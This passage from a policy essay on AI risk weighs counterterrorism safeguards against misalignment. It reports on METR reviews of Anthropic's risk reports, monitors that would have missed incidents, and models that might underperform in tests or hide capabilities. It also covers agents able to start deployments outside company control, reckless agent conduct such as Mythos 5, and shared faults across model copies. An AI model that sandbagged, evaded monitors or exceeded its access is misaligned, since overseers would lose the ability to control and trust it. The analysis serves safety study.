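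Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They thought the risk was probably low as of July and gave limited capability as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

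The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it. The review's findings fit Anthropic's admission in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe and that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

METR's reasoning resembles thinking about terrorism after 2001. METR was reassured by what the AI systems of July could not do, whatever they might tend to do, much as people were reassured by terrorists' lack of skill. Such reassurance lasts only until the missing abilities develop, and the abilities of AI models change every few months, whereas those of terrorists changed little over decades.

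METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The low-risk judgement might therefore need revising quickly. A month later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

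If limited ability is no longer a good reason to think AI systems are safe, developers will need evidence about how their systems tend to behave. That evidence is poor. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to pass the tests.

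### What the template still gets right

A defender of the counterterrorism template could reply that much of the work it inspired also helps against misalignment. A model that cannot find a flaw in a well-defended system cannot exploit one, whether for a criminal or during a badly configured test. METR could not have reached its judgement without tests of what models can do, many of which companies built with human attackers in mind.

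A person who wants a model's help has reason to get its best performance, but a misaligned model might perform below its ability in a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore begins its case by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and lists among its limitations that it may have underestimated them. Tests of novices are also less relevant here than tests of models working alone, because an AI system that started an attack would not need to teach a beginner.

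Some safeguards work against both deliberate misuse and harm that no human attacker intends. Anthropic built Claude's cyber filters to stop users from attacking other people, and switched them off for the security tests. When it later ran the filters on the records of the three main incidents, it found that they would have blocked all three. The exercises openly told Claude to attack something, which could have made the attacks easier to detect. But when Anthropic scored the model's actions without the instructions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of the steps in each record, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

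Safeguards on the weapon itself depend even less on who is behind an attack. A DNA manufacturer that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer is a terrorist or an AI agent. Similarly, once a software flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whether human or AI.

A further defence is that a misaligned system might use the same weapons as a terrorist and would then face many of the same barriers. An AI system has no hands, so to make a biological weapon it would need robots, or people it had deceived or paid, and it would have to get materials without attracting attention. The attack-stage model would still apply, although estimates for each stage based on human novices would not.

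An AI system could also do serious damage without chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The controls inherited from counterterrorism are good at protecting a few dangerous things from outsiders, but an AI agent already working inside a company can use the access it was given to delete records, spoil research or give misleading advice.

### The AI system as an insider

One possible fix is to treat the AI system as an insider whom an employer cannot fully trust. This approach does not assume a skill gap or depend on identifying a malicious user. It also suggests sensible precautions, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and monitoring it after approval, as American laboratories had to do with their staff after the Ivins case.

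METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to this approach. It assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), an automated summary of METR's work, METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small deployments outside their company's control, but could not have made them very robust.

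The analogy is better than the picture of a novice with a chatbot, but it fails in several ways. Employers rely on staff having a lot to lose, and can often notice when someone's life is going wrong. An AI system has no career or family to lose, and no private life in which warning signs might appear.

Unlike human insiders, copies of a model also share the same faults. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of abusing their access, the employer should expect about one offender, and the other 999 may catch that person. A fault in a model could affect all 1,000 copies at once. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, for example, the model carried on after acknowledging that the company was real. Having one copy check another's work is therefore a much weaker safeguard than having two people share responsibility for a vault.

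An AI company has one advantage over an employer: it can put a model back in the same situation a hundred times and change one detail to see what makes a difference. Anthropic's researchers did something very similar with Claude, and the results overturned their first explanation.

The analogy also carries over an old assumption about motive, since "insider threat" suggests a spy or a saboteur. A company looking for disloyalty might overlook an agent that is trying too hard to follow its instructions. Mythos 5 behaved more like a reckless employee than a treacherous one. Employers are familiar with reckless staff too, so the analogy can still be useful if companies test for carelessness as thoroughly as for betrayal.

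### Accidents and harm that builds up

Some failures involve neither a malicious user nor a misbehaving model. The Next Web reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its biological weapons filters from May 2025 until April 2026. This safeguard against terrorists was missing without any attacker having to defeat it. The danger was probably small, because a catastrophe would have required a contractor who wanted to cause one. But a company that judges its safety by how well its filters resist attack can overlook the possibility that they are not running.

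Other harms have no single moment of failure. Grey and Segerie use the term "systemic risks" for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as people build AI into the economy and government. Their examples, none of which requires an AI system to malfunction, include mass unemployment, concentrated power, so much generated text that truth becomes harder to recognise, and people losing skills as they hand tasks over to machines.

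Today's AI agents are very capable but unreliable. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that this unreliability protects people from an AI takeover for now. Making the agents reliable will mostly mean reorganising human work around them, and Skorburg fears that reorganisation more than an AI rebellion.

These claims are much harder to test than a claim about a break-in, because unemployment and concentrated power have many causes and people may adapt. Many of the changes also bring benefits, so a company can't simply refuse to take part in them the way it would refuse to help build a bomb.

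Laws that count each incident separately would miss this kind of harm, just as they would miss a long series of small extortion attacks. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day about medical care or welfare payments and gets one in 10,000 seriously wrong. It would harm about 36,500 people a year, but no single mistake would come near California's threshold for catastrophic risk. Assessments of misalignment can have a similar gap. According to URIBurner, METR's report on agents inside AI companies excluded indirect undermining of human control.

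Regulators could find frequent small errors by counting them across all of a system's users, much as medical authorities track the side effects of drugs. A gradual loss of human skill would be harder to count. A hospital that relies on AI for diagnosis may slowly lose the doctors who could have caught the AI's mistakes, and each step may save money and improve patients' care at the time.
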